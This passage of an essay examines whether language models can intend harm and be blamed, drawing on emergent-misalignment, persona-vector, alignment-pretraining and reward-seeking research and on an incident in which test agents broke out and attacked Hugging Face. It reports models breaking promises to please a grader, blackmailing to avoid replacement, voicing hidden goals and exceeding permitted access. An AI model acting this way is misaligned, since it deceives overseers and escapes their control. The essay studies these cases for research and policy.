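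None of the 6,000 answers expressed a wish to enslave anyone, so the models did not learn to express one by copying the new examples. Copying text they had seen much earlier is a better explanation. According to Marks and colleagues, who proposed the persona selection model, training on an answer makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. Someone who slips security flaws into a stranger's program may well be malicious, and malicious people in books and on the web also do other harmful things. Marks and colleagues also mention a model that learned to use old-fashioned names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, apparently because the training had made the assistant more like someone from the nineteenth century.

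This also explains why, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports, the malice did not appear in a control experiment where the original researchers presented the insecure code as educational. Someone who writes flawed code for a teacher who asked for it is only being helpful. Marks and colleagues describe how developers now use this effect deliberately. If developers have to train a model on examples of bad conduct, they can change the prompts to ask for that conduct, so that the examples no longer suggest a bad character.

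Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the finding in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained copies of GPT-4o, each on bad advice in one of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. All of the copies became broadly misaligned. When a user asked the copy trained on bad car advice for ways to get money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

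Wang and colleagues then got a similar result without giving the model any bad answers to copy. The reasoning model o3-mini wrote its own answers, and a grading program rewarded the wrong ones. The reward was only a number, but the model still became misaligned in areas the training had not covered. In its working notes, it sometimes described itself as having another character, such as a "bad boy" persona. The researchers suspect that the reward activated something already in the network. If so, the model had learned the character by copying human text, and the reward brought it out.

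Training the misaligned GPT-4o on just 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all of its misalignment. A person who really wanted to enslave humanity would be unlikely to give up that aim after so few programming exercises, but the comparison is not entirely fair, because such training changes the network directly and gives it no chance to resist.

### A feature for bad characters

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that separates a model's internal activity into features, each of which tends to be active for a certain kind of text. Of about 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 that had become more active after the bad training, increased the activity of each one in the original model, and kept the ten that most affected its behaviour.

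They called the most powerful of these the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary documents it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. When they raised it in the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers in the style of a cartoon villain. Lowering it in the misaligned models reduced the bad behaviour. Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm.

This is much better evidence for copying than a resemblance between a model's words and a villain's, because the same internal feature is involved in both and changing it changes what the model does. But the feature would probably also be active while a model wrote the warlord's threat to the village, which endangers nobody. So a feature for villainy alone cannot show that a model intends to harm someone.

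Gupta and colleagues tested tools that other researchers had built to detect deception from a model's internal activity. They used honest examples, such as sarcasm, characters who unknowingly say something false, and an actor rehearsing a deceptive line. The tools often classified these examples as deception. The tools may have been detecting subjects and styles associated with deception rather than an attempt to deceive.

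Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a simpler way to find such features. Researchers compare a model's average internal activity when its answers show a trait, such as evil or flattery, with its average activity when they don't. The difference is a list of numbers called a persona vector. Adding the "evil" vector to the activity of two small models made them write about unethical acts. The vector was also active before a model began an evil answer, so it could help predict one.

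Anthropic gives Bing's threats as an example of the sudden changes of character it hopes to detect. If someone had measured an "evil" vector in Bing just before it threatened Seth Lazar and found it highly active, that would be evidence that a hostile character produced the threat. We still would not know whether the character was trying to frighten him or merely talked in a nasty way.

### Where the bad characters come from

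Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried to trace such features back to human writing. They used four openly available models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice made these models give misaligned answers to between 17 and 35 per cent of test questions. In Gemma 3 27B, artificially raising a single feature had a stronger effect than the training, bringing the figure to 62 per cent. Features chosen at random had almost no effect in the models where they tried this.

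Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most strongly. Many were about villains, domination or manipulation. They included descriptions of fictional characters from fan sites, as well as blogs and opinion pieces on political or moral subjects. The researchers could not check whether these documents were in the models' training data, which the developers have not published, but the models had probably been trained on many similar ones.

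Training models on more of the texts that bad characters may come from mostly did not make the models bad. Vetter and colleagues took the documents that activated a feature most, added a suitable user request to each, tidied them up and trained models on them. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6 per cent, and in that case about a third of all answers were incoherent. Training had a clearer effect when another language model wrote new requests and responses based on the same documents. Gemma 3 27B then gave misaligned answers 10.4 per cent of the time, with fewer than 10 per cent incoherent. When the new requests and responses were based on random documents instead, the same model gave misaligned answers 4.0 per cent of the time.

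The difference shows that what a model has read does not determine how it will behave. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the bad characters already exist after pre-training and that later training attaches one of them to the assistant. Villainous replies to requests would be evidence that the assistant is a villain, while stories about villains would not. The researchers could not tell whether the format of the examples or the style of machine-written text mattered more.

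Unusual training of any kind may also produce some of the measured malice. Gupta and colleagues trained a small model on unpopular tastes in art and design, which have nothing to do with harm, and 5.9 per cent of its coherent answers then counted as misaligned. When different AI judges, with slightly different cut-off points, scored the same set of answers, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. Neither effect is large enough to explain rates such as 62 per cent, but small differences between studies mean little.

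### Raising a model on stories about AI

Human writing about AI often describes machines that lie, seize power or refuse to be switched off. A model trained on this writing may learn to behave the same way when it plays an AI assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models from scratch on different collections of text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from about 550 billion tokens.

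One model received ordinary web text. A second received text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. Two more received ordinary text plus machine-written documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. One model's documents described AI systems that behaved badly in difficult situations, and the other's described systems that behaved well. The documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction.

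Tice and colleagues then asked each model thousands of questions about what it would do as an AI assistant, each with one good and one bad option. Some questions described situations like those in the added documents, and others did not.

| Text used in training | Bad option chosen, similar situations | Bad option chosen, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
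| Ordinary text plus documents about bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about good AI | 9% | 6% |

These results are more direct evidence of copying than the others, because the researchers controlled the models' training text. Documents about good AI had a very large effect, even in situations the documents did not cover. Adding documents about bad AI made only a small difference, perhaps because ordinary text already contains so many of them.

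All four models then went through the same further training as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about good AI chose the bad option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on extra documents about bad AI now also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make such conduct easier to suppress in later training.

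The experiment provides little evidence about goals. The models chose between two written options and could not carry out either. They were also far less capable than current models, and Tice and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning. The experiment measured roughly what the network predicted an AI assistant would do.

### The secret about paperclips

The clearest example of a copied aim is the supposed wish to make paperclips that appeared when Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private notes. In the rest of the notes, the model wrote that nobody could detect this goal unless it raised the subject, and that it should steer the conversation towards the user's needs. It then gave the user an ordinary, harmless answer.

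The notes look like scheming, but the researchers had written the half-sentence that required a secret goal, much as Nim's trainers had prompted his signs. The model's answer was also much the same as one from an assistant with no secret goal. To show that the goal was guiding the model, someone would have to give the model a chance to make paperclips against the user's interests and see whether it did.

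### Siding with the grader

Reinforcement learning, in which a program called a grader scores what a model does, could give the model aims that do not depend on which characters it has read about. The grader usually rewards what the developers want, so a model that tries to score well behaves just like one that tries to do what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart.

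Researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 model that the company had saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained both on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders insist on honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped.

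Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. Højmark and colleagues counted how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

One way to compare the gaps is to use odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For the late version, the belief that the grader rewards finishing the task multiplied the odds of a broken promise by

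(0.87 ÷ 0.13) ÷ (0.09 ÷ 0.91) ≈ 68

The same calculation gives about 2 for the early version. In one example that Højmark and colleagues selected, the late version wrote that OpenAI's leaders would regard a broken commitment as a failure. It concluded that the grader would check only whether the tests passed, wrote "This is explicit deception", and went ahead.

To rule out simple imitation, Højmark and colleagues made sure the documents described what the grader and the leaders wanted but never showed an AI system acting on it. A model could learn from them that the grader liked finished tasks, but not that it should break a promise for the grader's sake.

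The same trend appeared in harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Over the course of reinforcement learning, the models increasingly followed the grader's preference over that of users or OpenAI's leaders, and even over invented European laws. When the documents described a conflict that didn't involve the grader, the models' preferences changed much less. In another model, training that had rewarded cheating on programming tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points.

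Copying may still play some part. Human writing often describes pupils who work out what the examiner wants, and reinforcement learning could have selected that sort of character, as it seems to have selected the "bad boy" in Wang and colleagues' experiment. But the early and late versions of o3 had the same pre-training text, so that text alone cannot explain why they differed, and the reward must have contributed.

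This is good evidence of goal pursuit, but the trend comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and from versions of o3 that OpenAI had not given safety training. The extra documents might also have changed the models in other ways. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to find documents that worked, so a negative result with another model could mean that the model has no goal involving the grader or that the documents failed.

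The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also been trained with reinforcement learning, and most of them were trying to find out how the scorer worked. Their methods owed a lot to human writing about hacking. But villains in science fiction don't have this aim, and rewards probably did more to shape it than human writing did.

### Whether a copied motive can guide action

A motive can come from fiction and still guide what somebody does. Don Quixote got his ambitions from novels about knights, and because of them he deliberately charged at windmills that he mistook for giants. Evidence that a motive was copied therefore counts against intention only if the motive has no further effect on behaviour.

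One way to test whether a motive guides a model's behaviour is to see whether the behaviour changes when the opportunity to act on that motive appears or disappears. The blackmail passes this test, because the models largely stopped when there was nothing to prevent. The paperclip goal remains untested, because nobody gave the model an opportunity to pursue it. The aim of pleasing the grader is the clearest case, since the late version of o3 kept or broke its promise depending on what it believed the grader would reward.

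Changing the internal state that carries a model's motive should also change its behaviour, but the evidence for this is less complete. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) suggests that training a model to act like a humanlike character may lead it to develop internal machinery that imitates emotions. The researchers found that the model's representations of emotions, which were based on people's, influenced how often it resorted to blackmail. They call these "functional emotions" and do not claim that the model feels anything.

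That comes close to showing that something copied from people can guide a harmful act. But an emotion or a toxic persona is not an intention. A bad temper makes a man more likely to shout or slam doors, but it isn't a plan to do either. In the rhyme experiments, researchers found features for the particular word a model was preparing to write. None of the studies in this section found a comparable state for a particular harm, such as threatening the executive to make him cancel the replacement. A representationalist would want to see such a state and to know that changing it changes the threat.

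An interpretationist needs only an aim that explains and predicts the model's behaviour. For the late version of o3, the aim of satisfying the grader explains why the model kept its promise in one case and broke it in the other. The blackmail is more doubtful, because a model trying to avoid replacement would behave in nearly the same way as one trying to complete the story. Putting the same conflict into a harmless story, as Summerfield and colleagues propose, would help to show which aim better explains the behaviour. So would a version in which the exciting next step in the plot did nothing to prevent the replacement.

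These experiments do not address two sceptical objections. Searle thought that only a being capable of conscious thoughts could really intend something, and Shanahan argues that an assistant has no needs or desires of its own that its goals could serve. The experiments measured what models wrote, which options they chose and how their internal activity affected both. A system that feels and wants nothing might produce the same results. In the description of the o3 experiment, "believes" refers only to what the documents had taught the model and how this affected its choices.

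People have to decide whether to let a model manage an office's email before anyone has settled Searle's argument that running a program is not enough for understanding. Gupta and colleagues accept that evidence of harmful behaviour can be enough to justify monitoring and further investigation, even when nobody has shown what causes the behaviour. They object only when researchers present such evidence as proof of what a model intends.

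## When a model could be blamed

To blame someone is to hold that they ought not to have done what they did and that it counts against them. People can monitor an agent or switch it off without blaming it, just as a farmer can fence in a dangerous bull without thinking that the bull has done wrong.

Blame is easy to confuse with other relations to a harm. Suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong tablet.

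| Relation to the harm | The hospital's case |
|---|---|
| Causing it | The nurse hands over a tablet that the pharmacist put in the wrong bottle. |
| Being at fault | She skips a check that would have revealed the mistake. |
| Being blameworthy | She is rested and knows the rule, but skips the check to get home early. |
| Being answerable | The hospital's director has to explain what happened and put it right. |

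A nurse who misses the check at the end of a thirty-hour shift she could not refuse is at fault but hardly blameworthy. The hospital's director is answerable for her mistake even if he has run the hospital well. In *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023) define accountability as answerability, which they think requires a recognised authority, the possibility of questioning, and limits on power.

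The agents that broke into Hugging Face caused harm, and a person who did the same would be at fault. Whether the agents were blameworthy depends on whether they are the kind of thing that can deserve blame.

### The usual conditions

Most accounts of blame require control and knowledge. We don't blame a man who breaks a vase during a seizure, or a doctor who prescribes a drug to a patient whose allergy she could not have known about.

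In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson started from how people feel when others treat them with ill will or indifference. Suppose a man treads on Ruth's hand. If somebody pushed him, she will not resent what he did, but she still sees him as someone she could resent. If he is severely deranged, she may stop seeing him that way and think instead about how to manage or treat him. Strawson called this the objective attitude, and engineers normally take it towards a model that misbehaves.

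John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave a more exact account of control in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They hold that people are responsible for what they do if it comes from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons. An ordinary shoplifter would leave a watch alone if a guard were looking, while someone with a severe compulsion might take it anyway. The process must enable people to recognise reasons in a fairly regular pattern, including some moral reasons. They don't have to act on those reasons reliably, as long as the same process would have led them to act differently for some sufficient reason. To make the process their own, people must also come to see themselves as the source of their actions and as fair targets for other people's reactions.

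Gary Watson distinguished two senses of responsibility in a 1996 essay. An act is attributable to someone if it shows what they stand for, as a cruel remark may show that a person is cruel. Holding someone accountable means making a demand of them, which makes sense only if they can understand the demand and answer it.

The warlord's threat to the village needs no excuse, because it wronged nobody. Nobody tested whether Bing would have stopped threatening Seth Lazar if he had given it a good reason, so that case provides little evidence. There is much more evidence about agents.

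### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that no current language model meets the conditions. His argument is about transformers, the network design that most language models use.

1. A being can be morally responsible only if it has commitment-bearing agency.
2. To have that, it needs intrinsic intentionality and must be capable of self-attributed action.
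3. Free will, in the sense that matters for responsibility, consists in this kind of agency.
4. Transformers have no intrinsic intentionality and are incapable of self-attributed action, so they have no free will in this sense.
5. It is therefore a mistake to hold transformers morally responsible.

People have commitment-bearing agency if their actions express commitments that they can justify or repudiate. Keshet contrasts someone who deliberately deceives another person with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. Many cases lie between these two. If a friend promises to collect Ruth from hospital and forgets, she can fairly blame him even though his forgetting does not express a commitment. The premise is more plausible if it means only that the person blamed must be capable of commitments.

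Intrinsic intentionality requires that the agent's states be about something for the agent itself. Keshet writes that a thermometer that wrongly shows 22 degrees has malfunctioned but is not mistaken. "For the agent itself" could mean that the agent uses the state to guide its actions, without anyone interpreting it. The notes of the agents at Hugging Face worked this way. It could also mean that the agent consciously grasps what the state is about. In that case, the premise makes consciousness a condition of responsibility, and the paper does not defend that condition separately.

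An agent capable of self-attributed action can recognise what it does as its own. Keshet sees no evidence of this in transformers, but researchers have found a little. Some models can tell their own words from words that somebody else inserted into their reply, though this is still much less than taking responsibility for an act.

The premise about free will is the least troublesome. Keshet identifies free will with acting for reasons and regarding one's actions as one's own, and says that it does not require actions to be undetermined. Compatibilists, who think that people can be free even if everything they do has sufficient causes, can accept this. He is also right that random sampling does not give a model free will, though it does not take free will away either. A woman who tosses a coin to choose between two good job offers is still responsible for the job she takes. Turning the temperature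 down until the model almost always writes the highest-scoring token would not change whether the model is an agent.

The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the claim that transformers lack the required capacities.

### Whether a statistical process can respond to reasons

To support that claim, Keshet points out that transformers learn to predict the next token and generate text by sampling, even when they produce reasoning before they answer. He concludes that "statistical correlations rather than reasons-responsive control" govern their behaviour.

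His description of training fits pre-training but leaves out reinforcement learning. More importantly, a process can be statistical and still respond to reasons. Suppose a doctor prescribes antibiotics to 90 per cent of her patients with bacterial infections and 5 per cent of those with viral ones. Her prescriptions are correlated with the type of infection because she responds to a reason. Neither the correlation nor the fact that her nerve cells follow the laws of chemistry shows that she ignores reasons.

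One can test whether a system responds to reasons by changing the reasons and watching what it does. The late version of OpenAI's o3 responded strongly to a selfish kind of reason, since it kept or broke its promise depending on what it had learned about the grader. Claude Opus 4.7 also responded somewhat to reasons we would call moral, since it entered a real company's system much less often when a notice forbade it.

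Other results are less favourable. When Claude Mythos 5 had better evidence that its target was real, it was far more likely to say so, but no less likely to act outside its test environment. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, it recognised the reason to stop but did not react to it. This does not automatically excuse the model, since they also hold weak-willed people responsible, and Mythos 5 did abandon its original route when the output stated outright that the target was on the public internet. But a reminder to stay within the task worked much better immediately before the next step than three steps earlier. Since the reason was equally strong in both places, this suggests that the model was responding partly to the position of the words.

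*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) summarises a common sceptical view that AI systems cannot act for reasons and merely act in accordance with them. A dog trained to stop at every kerb acts in accordance with a reason, the danger of traffic, but it will also stop at a kerb in an empty field, which shows that it is responding to the kerb rather than the danger. Researchers can test models in a similar way by keeping the reason and changing the wording, or by keeping the wording and changing the reason. Current agents would probably pass some of these tests and fail others.

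Keshet also points out that a model may say in one context that people ought to keep promises and justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two. How serious this problem is depends on whether responsibility belongs to the network or to a single conversation. If it belongs to a single conversation, two conversations can disagree about promises without either being inconsistent, just as two people can. It is still a problem if a model contradicts itself within one conversation and cannot recognize the contradiction.

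Another study, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), found that models' decisions can differ from their moral judgements. Models agreed almost completely with people about how responsible patients were for drinking, smoking, taking drugs or eating badly, but refused to act on such judgements in healthcare decisions. This need not mean that their moral talk lacks commitment, since a doctor may also hold a smoker responsible for smoking and think it wrong to treat him differently. The models were more lenient towards patients who had given up the habit, as many people would be.

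### Replies to three objections

Dennett's intentional stance lets us ascribe beliefs and desires to a system whenever doing so helps predict its behaviour. Keshet replies that this helps us anticipate behaviour but doesn't show that the beliefs mean anything to the system. An interpretationist would say that predictive success is enough for having beliefs, so Keshet's reply will persuade only people who already reject interpretationism. But an interpretationist can still agree that blame requires more than beliefs and desires. For example, interpretationists would say that Dennett's chess computer wants to win, but nobody blames it for taking a queen.

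Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, whether in a brain or a computer. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it. That is a good objection to crediting a lookup table with mental states, but functionalists also care about what happens between input and output. They would ask whether a network's inner states play the roles that commitments play in people, and the evidence on that is mixed.

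He replies to compatibilists that transformers fail their conditions too, because transformers do not evaluate reasons, recognise them as reasons or endorse what they write. But this reply repeats the claim he needs to prove.

*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, an essay Archer (2026) wrote with Nobel Suhendra, makes the sceptical case in a more testable form. They call language models "plot extenders". They argue that a person whose plan keeps failing can step back and ask whether it makes sense, but a model can only carry the plot forward, so it can never take responsibility for the plan as its own. The attack on Hugging Face partly fits this view, since hundreds of agents went to great lengths to satisfy a check that did not exist. But some agents did step back and refuse. Archer and Suhendra could say that a refusal merely extends a different plot, but then no behaviour could count against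 their view.

### Feeling, and some hard cases

Carissa Véliz defends a different condition in *Moral Zombies* (2021), that a moral agent must be sentient, or able to feel. She argues that something that has never felt pain or pleasure does not understand what it means to inflict pain, and that blame requires this understanding. In her view, algorithms resemble the zombies of philosophy, imaginary creatures that behave exactly like people but have no experiences.

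Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders took the opposite approach in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). For them, something is an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without being prompted, and can change the rules by which it does so. It is a moral agent, even without a mind, if its actions can cause moral good or evil. But they allowed that an artificial agent could be accountable, which for them means being the source of a good or bad act, without being responsible. They therefore disagree with Véliz less than the phrase "moral agent" suggests.

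We blame companies for their decisions, though a company is presumably not conscious. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Christian List argues that a company can be fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice that matters morally, can understand and judge the options, and controls which one it takes. He thinks an AI system could in principle meet the same conditions.

Psychopaths, small children and companies each lack something that an ordinary adult has.

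| Case | Can it feel? | Does it grasp moral reasons? | Do we usually blame it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopath | Yes, though with little empathy or guilt | Knows the rules but may not see why they matter | Yes, though philosophers disagree |
| Small child | Yes | Only a little | Hardly, though parents scold it |
| Company | Presumably not | Through its staff and procedures | Yes |
| Language model agent | Unknown | Can state and apply them, unevenly | Disputed |

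Feeling and intention are not enough for blame. A two-year-old can hurt someone on purpose and knows what pain is like, but can't yet weigh that person's pain against what he wants.

Psychopaths know what pain is like and care little about other people's, so their case does not settle whether feeling is necessary. A better test for Véliz's view is a person born unable to feel physical pain. She can learn from others that stabbing hurts, and we would blame her for stabbing someone. Véliz could answer that this person still knows grief and fear, which give her some idea of what suffering is. That seems right, so no human case shows what a system with no feelings at all could understand.

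Companies are the best case for blame without consciousness, but they are made up of conscious people. When a company ignores a warning about its brakes, the engineers and managers who read the warning know what a crash does to a body. One could say that the company's moral understanding comes from them. A model has only learned from what people wrote, and it contains no people who could feel ashamed. List's comparison shows that an agent doesn't have to be conscious as a whole to be blamed, but it leaves open whether blame would make sense if no part of the agent were conscious.

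### The responsibility gap

If models cannot be blamed, it may seem that nobody can. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that we can fairly hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour. A machine that keeps learning may behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted. The machine can't be responsible either, so some of the harms it causes are nobody's responsibility.

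One reply is that people can be responsible without foreseeing exactly what will happen. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security officer, compared a model to a tiger in an interview with the Associated Press (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). If the owner leaves the cage unlocked, he is responsible for what the tiger does, even though he did not intend it and did not know whom it would bite.

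The record of the attack on Hugging Face suggests that any gap was small. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) assembled a timeline from OpenAI's own disclosures in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. On 26 May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden access to the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff advised that the tests did not have to stop. On 5 July another alert showed that agents had taken administrator-level control of the package store. OpenAI made partial repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, a few days before the attack. Perhaps nobody at OpenAI could have predicted that the agents would choose Hugging Face, but people there knew that agents were escaping their limits and had the power to stop them.

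Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He argues that responsibility is a flexible set of practices that can extend to new kinds of technology. People can answer for a system, explain it and change it even when no single person deserves resentment for what it did.

But there could still be a gap in responsibility if a developer took every reasonable precaution and an agent deliberately did harm anyway. This gap is a moral problem only if the act looks like a wrong that somebody committed. If the agent has no more intentions than the weather, the harm is a misfortune and nobody needs to be blamed. Someone who is certain that models have no intentions should therefore worry less about this kind of gap than someone who thinks they have them.

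### The dispute over "rogue" agents

In 2026 the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta turned these questions into a public argument about words. In *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, Salvaggio (2026) accuses the industry of explaining what models do only by what they supposedly want. He thinks this moves accountability from the companies to the machines. His longer Cybernetic Forests essay, *Models Don't Go Rogue*, lists the human decisions behind the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had turned off safeguards, left a route to the internet, and given the agents impossible tasks with no way to quit. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, 93 per cent were ones no model had ever solved.

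Higgins (2026) argues in *There are no "rogue" AI agents* that "rogue" implies an independent decision to do something forbidden, and that nothing known about the incidents suggests such a decision. He was writing mostly about agents that hacked government websites while collecting data, and it is unclear what those agents had been told. His claim does not fit the Hugging Face incident, where the instructions permitted exploiting only one specified weakness. One agent there noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then decided to continue because its peers were doing it.

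Several institutions have also advised against describing AI in human terms. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* (2026) reports that the Associated Press told journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". The column compares the agents to a child who worked out a hotel's Wi-Fi password to play a game. Nobody would say she had "escaped containment". The comparison is a good argument against alarming language but not against talk of intention, because the child certainly meant to get online. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) recommends that laws use "decide" only for people and institutions.

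Critics on the other side think that denying intent protects companies too. In a blog post, *Why aren't AI companies being charged for hacking?*, the programmer mortoray (2026) observes that the companies present their systems as acting autonomously and without intent, which leaves no one who meant to break in. According to Tucker, OpenAI called its models' behaviour "unexpected" and "unprecedented". In *Virtual Intelligence and the Accountability Chain*, chorrocks complains of "liability laundering" by companies that describe their models as neutral tools shaped entirely by what users type. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) warns that if liability depends on intention, people who use programs that have none might escape it.

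The blog post proposes finding the intent in the company's choices of training text, rewards, tools and settings. Those choices can show that a company wanted a model that could hack, but not that it wanted the model to hack Hugging Face, just as teaching people to pick locks doesn't show that a locksmith's school wants them to commit burglary. The choices are better evidence of recklessness or negligence.

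Blaming a model need not reduce the blame on the company that made it, though both sides tend to assume that it does. If a nightclub hires a doorman it knows to be violent, and he beats up a customer, he is fully to blame and so is the club. The club would be no less to blame if it had used a vicious dog instead. So how much a model's maker is at fault depends little on whether the model intended harm. Salvaggio himself allows for this. He finds it useful to ask what a model is trying to do, and criticises those who treat language models as completely predictable, since text that executes code acts on the world with or without intent.

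Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some autonomy while people set its objectives and conditions of use. The term doesn't imply humanlike intentions or moral responsibility, so people on both sides of the debate could use it.

### Whom people blame

Even if the fixed-quantity view is bad philosophy, it may describe how people think. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer asked 513 people about an agent that knowingly risked serious harm in a farming project. The agent was a human, a group or a robot run by AI, and the harm either occurred or did not. People's judgements of blame, wrongness and recklessness were fairly similar for all three agents. When they could say that the robot "knew" only in a figurative sense, they mostly did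 not. Oddly, they blamed the robot less when the harm occurred than when it did not. Stuart and Kneer suspected that people were wary of excusing the humans behind the robot.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) described an AI system that made money by hacking bank accounts. They varied who had chosen the goal and the method, and asked just over 50 British and American participants in each condition to rate blame from 0 to 100.

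| Who chose what | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose both the goal and the hacking | 47 | 87 |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 |

People blamed the AI more than the user once the AI had chosen the method. In the last condition, the AI also wanted money to gain power, but people did not blame it more for that. They seem to have cared more about who chose the harmful act than about whether the ultimate aim was sinister. The drop in the user's blame does not prove that the AI shielded the user from blame, because a user who only asks for money has done less wrong. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, people judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI, even for the same action. Adding the developer to the story lowered the user's share of causal responsibility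 but not the AI's.

These ratings used a separate scale for each party, so participants could blame everyone heavily. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead had 199 Americans act as jurors and divide the fault in percentages among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. The participants first learned that legal fault involves a lack of care, a causal contribution and foreseeable harm. In one case, scammers cloned a woman's voice from her TikTok videos to fake her kidnapping, and her husband did not check whether it was real. About 36 per cent of participants assigned some fault to the AI.

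The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked people to divide the blame again without it. In between 27 and 73 per cent of the cases where people had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, some of its share went to the user or the victim rather than the deployer. So telling people not to blame the machine may not be enough to direct their blame to the company that deployed it.

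Some evidence also supports Salvaggio's worry. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study by Joo in which people who saw more of a mind in an AI blamed it more and held the human less accountable. But all these studies used short written stories that state what each party did. Real observers of a break-in learn about it from company statements and headlines, which may affect whom they blame more than the facts of the case do.

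Many people are evidently willing to blame an AI without caring about it or thinking they could wrong it. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reports research in which people placed AI and robots at the edge of their moral concern, further out than apple trees and murderers.

### What blaming a model would involve

When Ruth blames the friend who forgot her, she judges that he let her down, feels hurt, and expects an explanation and an apology. If he keeps doing it, she may stop relying on him. Each of these responses would change if the friend were a language model.

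Someone can judge that an agent acted badly without hearing from it. Demanding an explanation is harder. A model will readily explain itself and apologise, but Anthropic found that Mythos 5 gave contradictory answers about whether its target was real, and training on human text would produce fluent apologies whether or not they were sincere. The run that did the harm has usually ended, so in a later conversation the model can only apologise for something it has no record of.

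Floridi and Sanders proposed that people could censure an artificial agent by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. Developers already do all of these things to models, but they also do them to software that nobody blames. These measures are punishment only if they express condemnation and harm the recipient. Deletion can't harm a model that has no interests, and if a model does have interests, whoever decides to delete it should first ask whether it deserves deletion. Retraining looks more like Strawson's objective attitude, since it changes the model without having to persuade it of anything.

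Sanctions might still work as deterrents. Models trained with reinforcement learning respond strongly to what they expect a grader to reward, so they might avoid conduct they expect to bring a penalty. But a model might learn only to satisfy whoever imposes the penalty, as the late version of o3 sided with its grader. Threatening a sanction could also provoke harm, since the threat of replacement was one of the conditions under which models in the simulated office turned to blackmail.

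Losing trust is the part of blame that applies most easily to AI agents. Lopez (2026), founder of the AI Rights Institute, argues in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that corporate liability does not reach agents with no owner, and calls for an "AI credit system". A bad record could keep an agent away from sensitive systems whether or not it deserved blame, as a bad credit record keeps a borrower from getting a loan. But the record has to be tied to something that lasts longer than one run of an agent, or every new run would start with a clean record.

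Parents scold a small child before he can fully deserve it, partly so that he will come to see why hitting is wrong. A rebuke could work similarly on an agent during a task, because it becomes part of the text the agent continues from. The reminders that stopped Mythos 5 worked this way. But the agent will start its next run without the reminder unless somebody adds it again, whereas a child who accepts a scolding will still remember it the following week.

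## Who answers in law when a model causes harm

Courts can often decide who pays for a harm without settling whether a model intended it, because many legal rules do not depend on intention. A shopkeeper who leaves a wet floor unmarked may owe money to a customer who slips, even if he meant no harm. Other rules depend on what somebody meant or knew, so a court applying them has to decide whose intentions or knowledge are relevant.

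| Route | Who answers | Whose state of mind matters |
|---|---|---|
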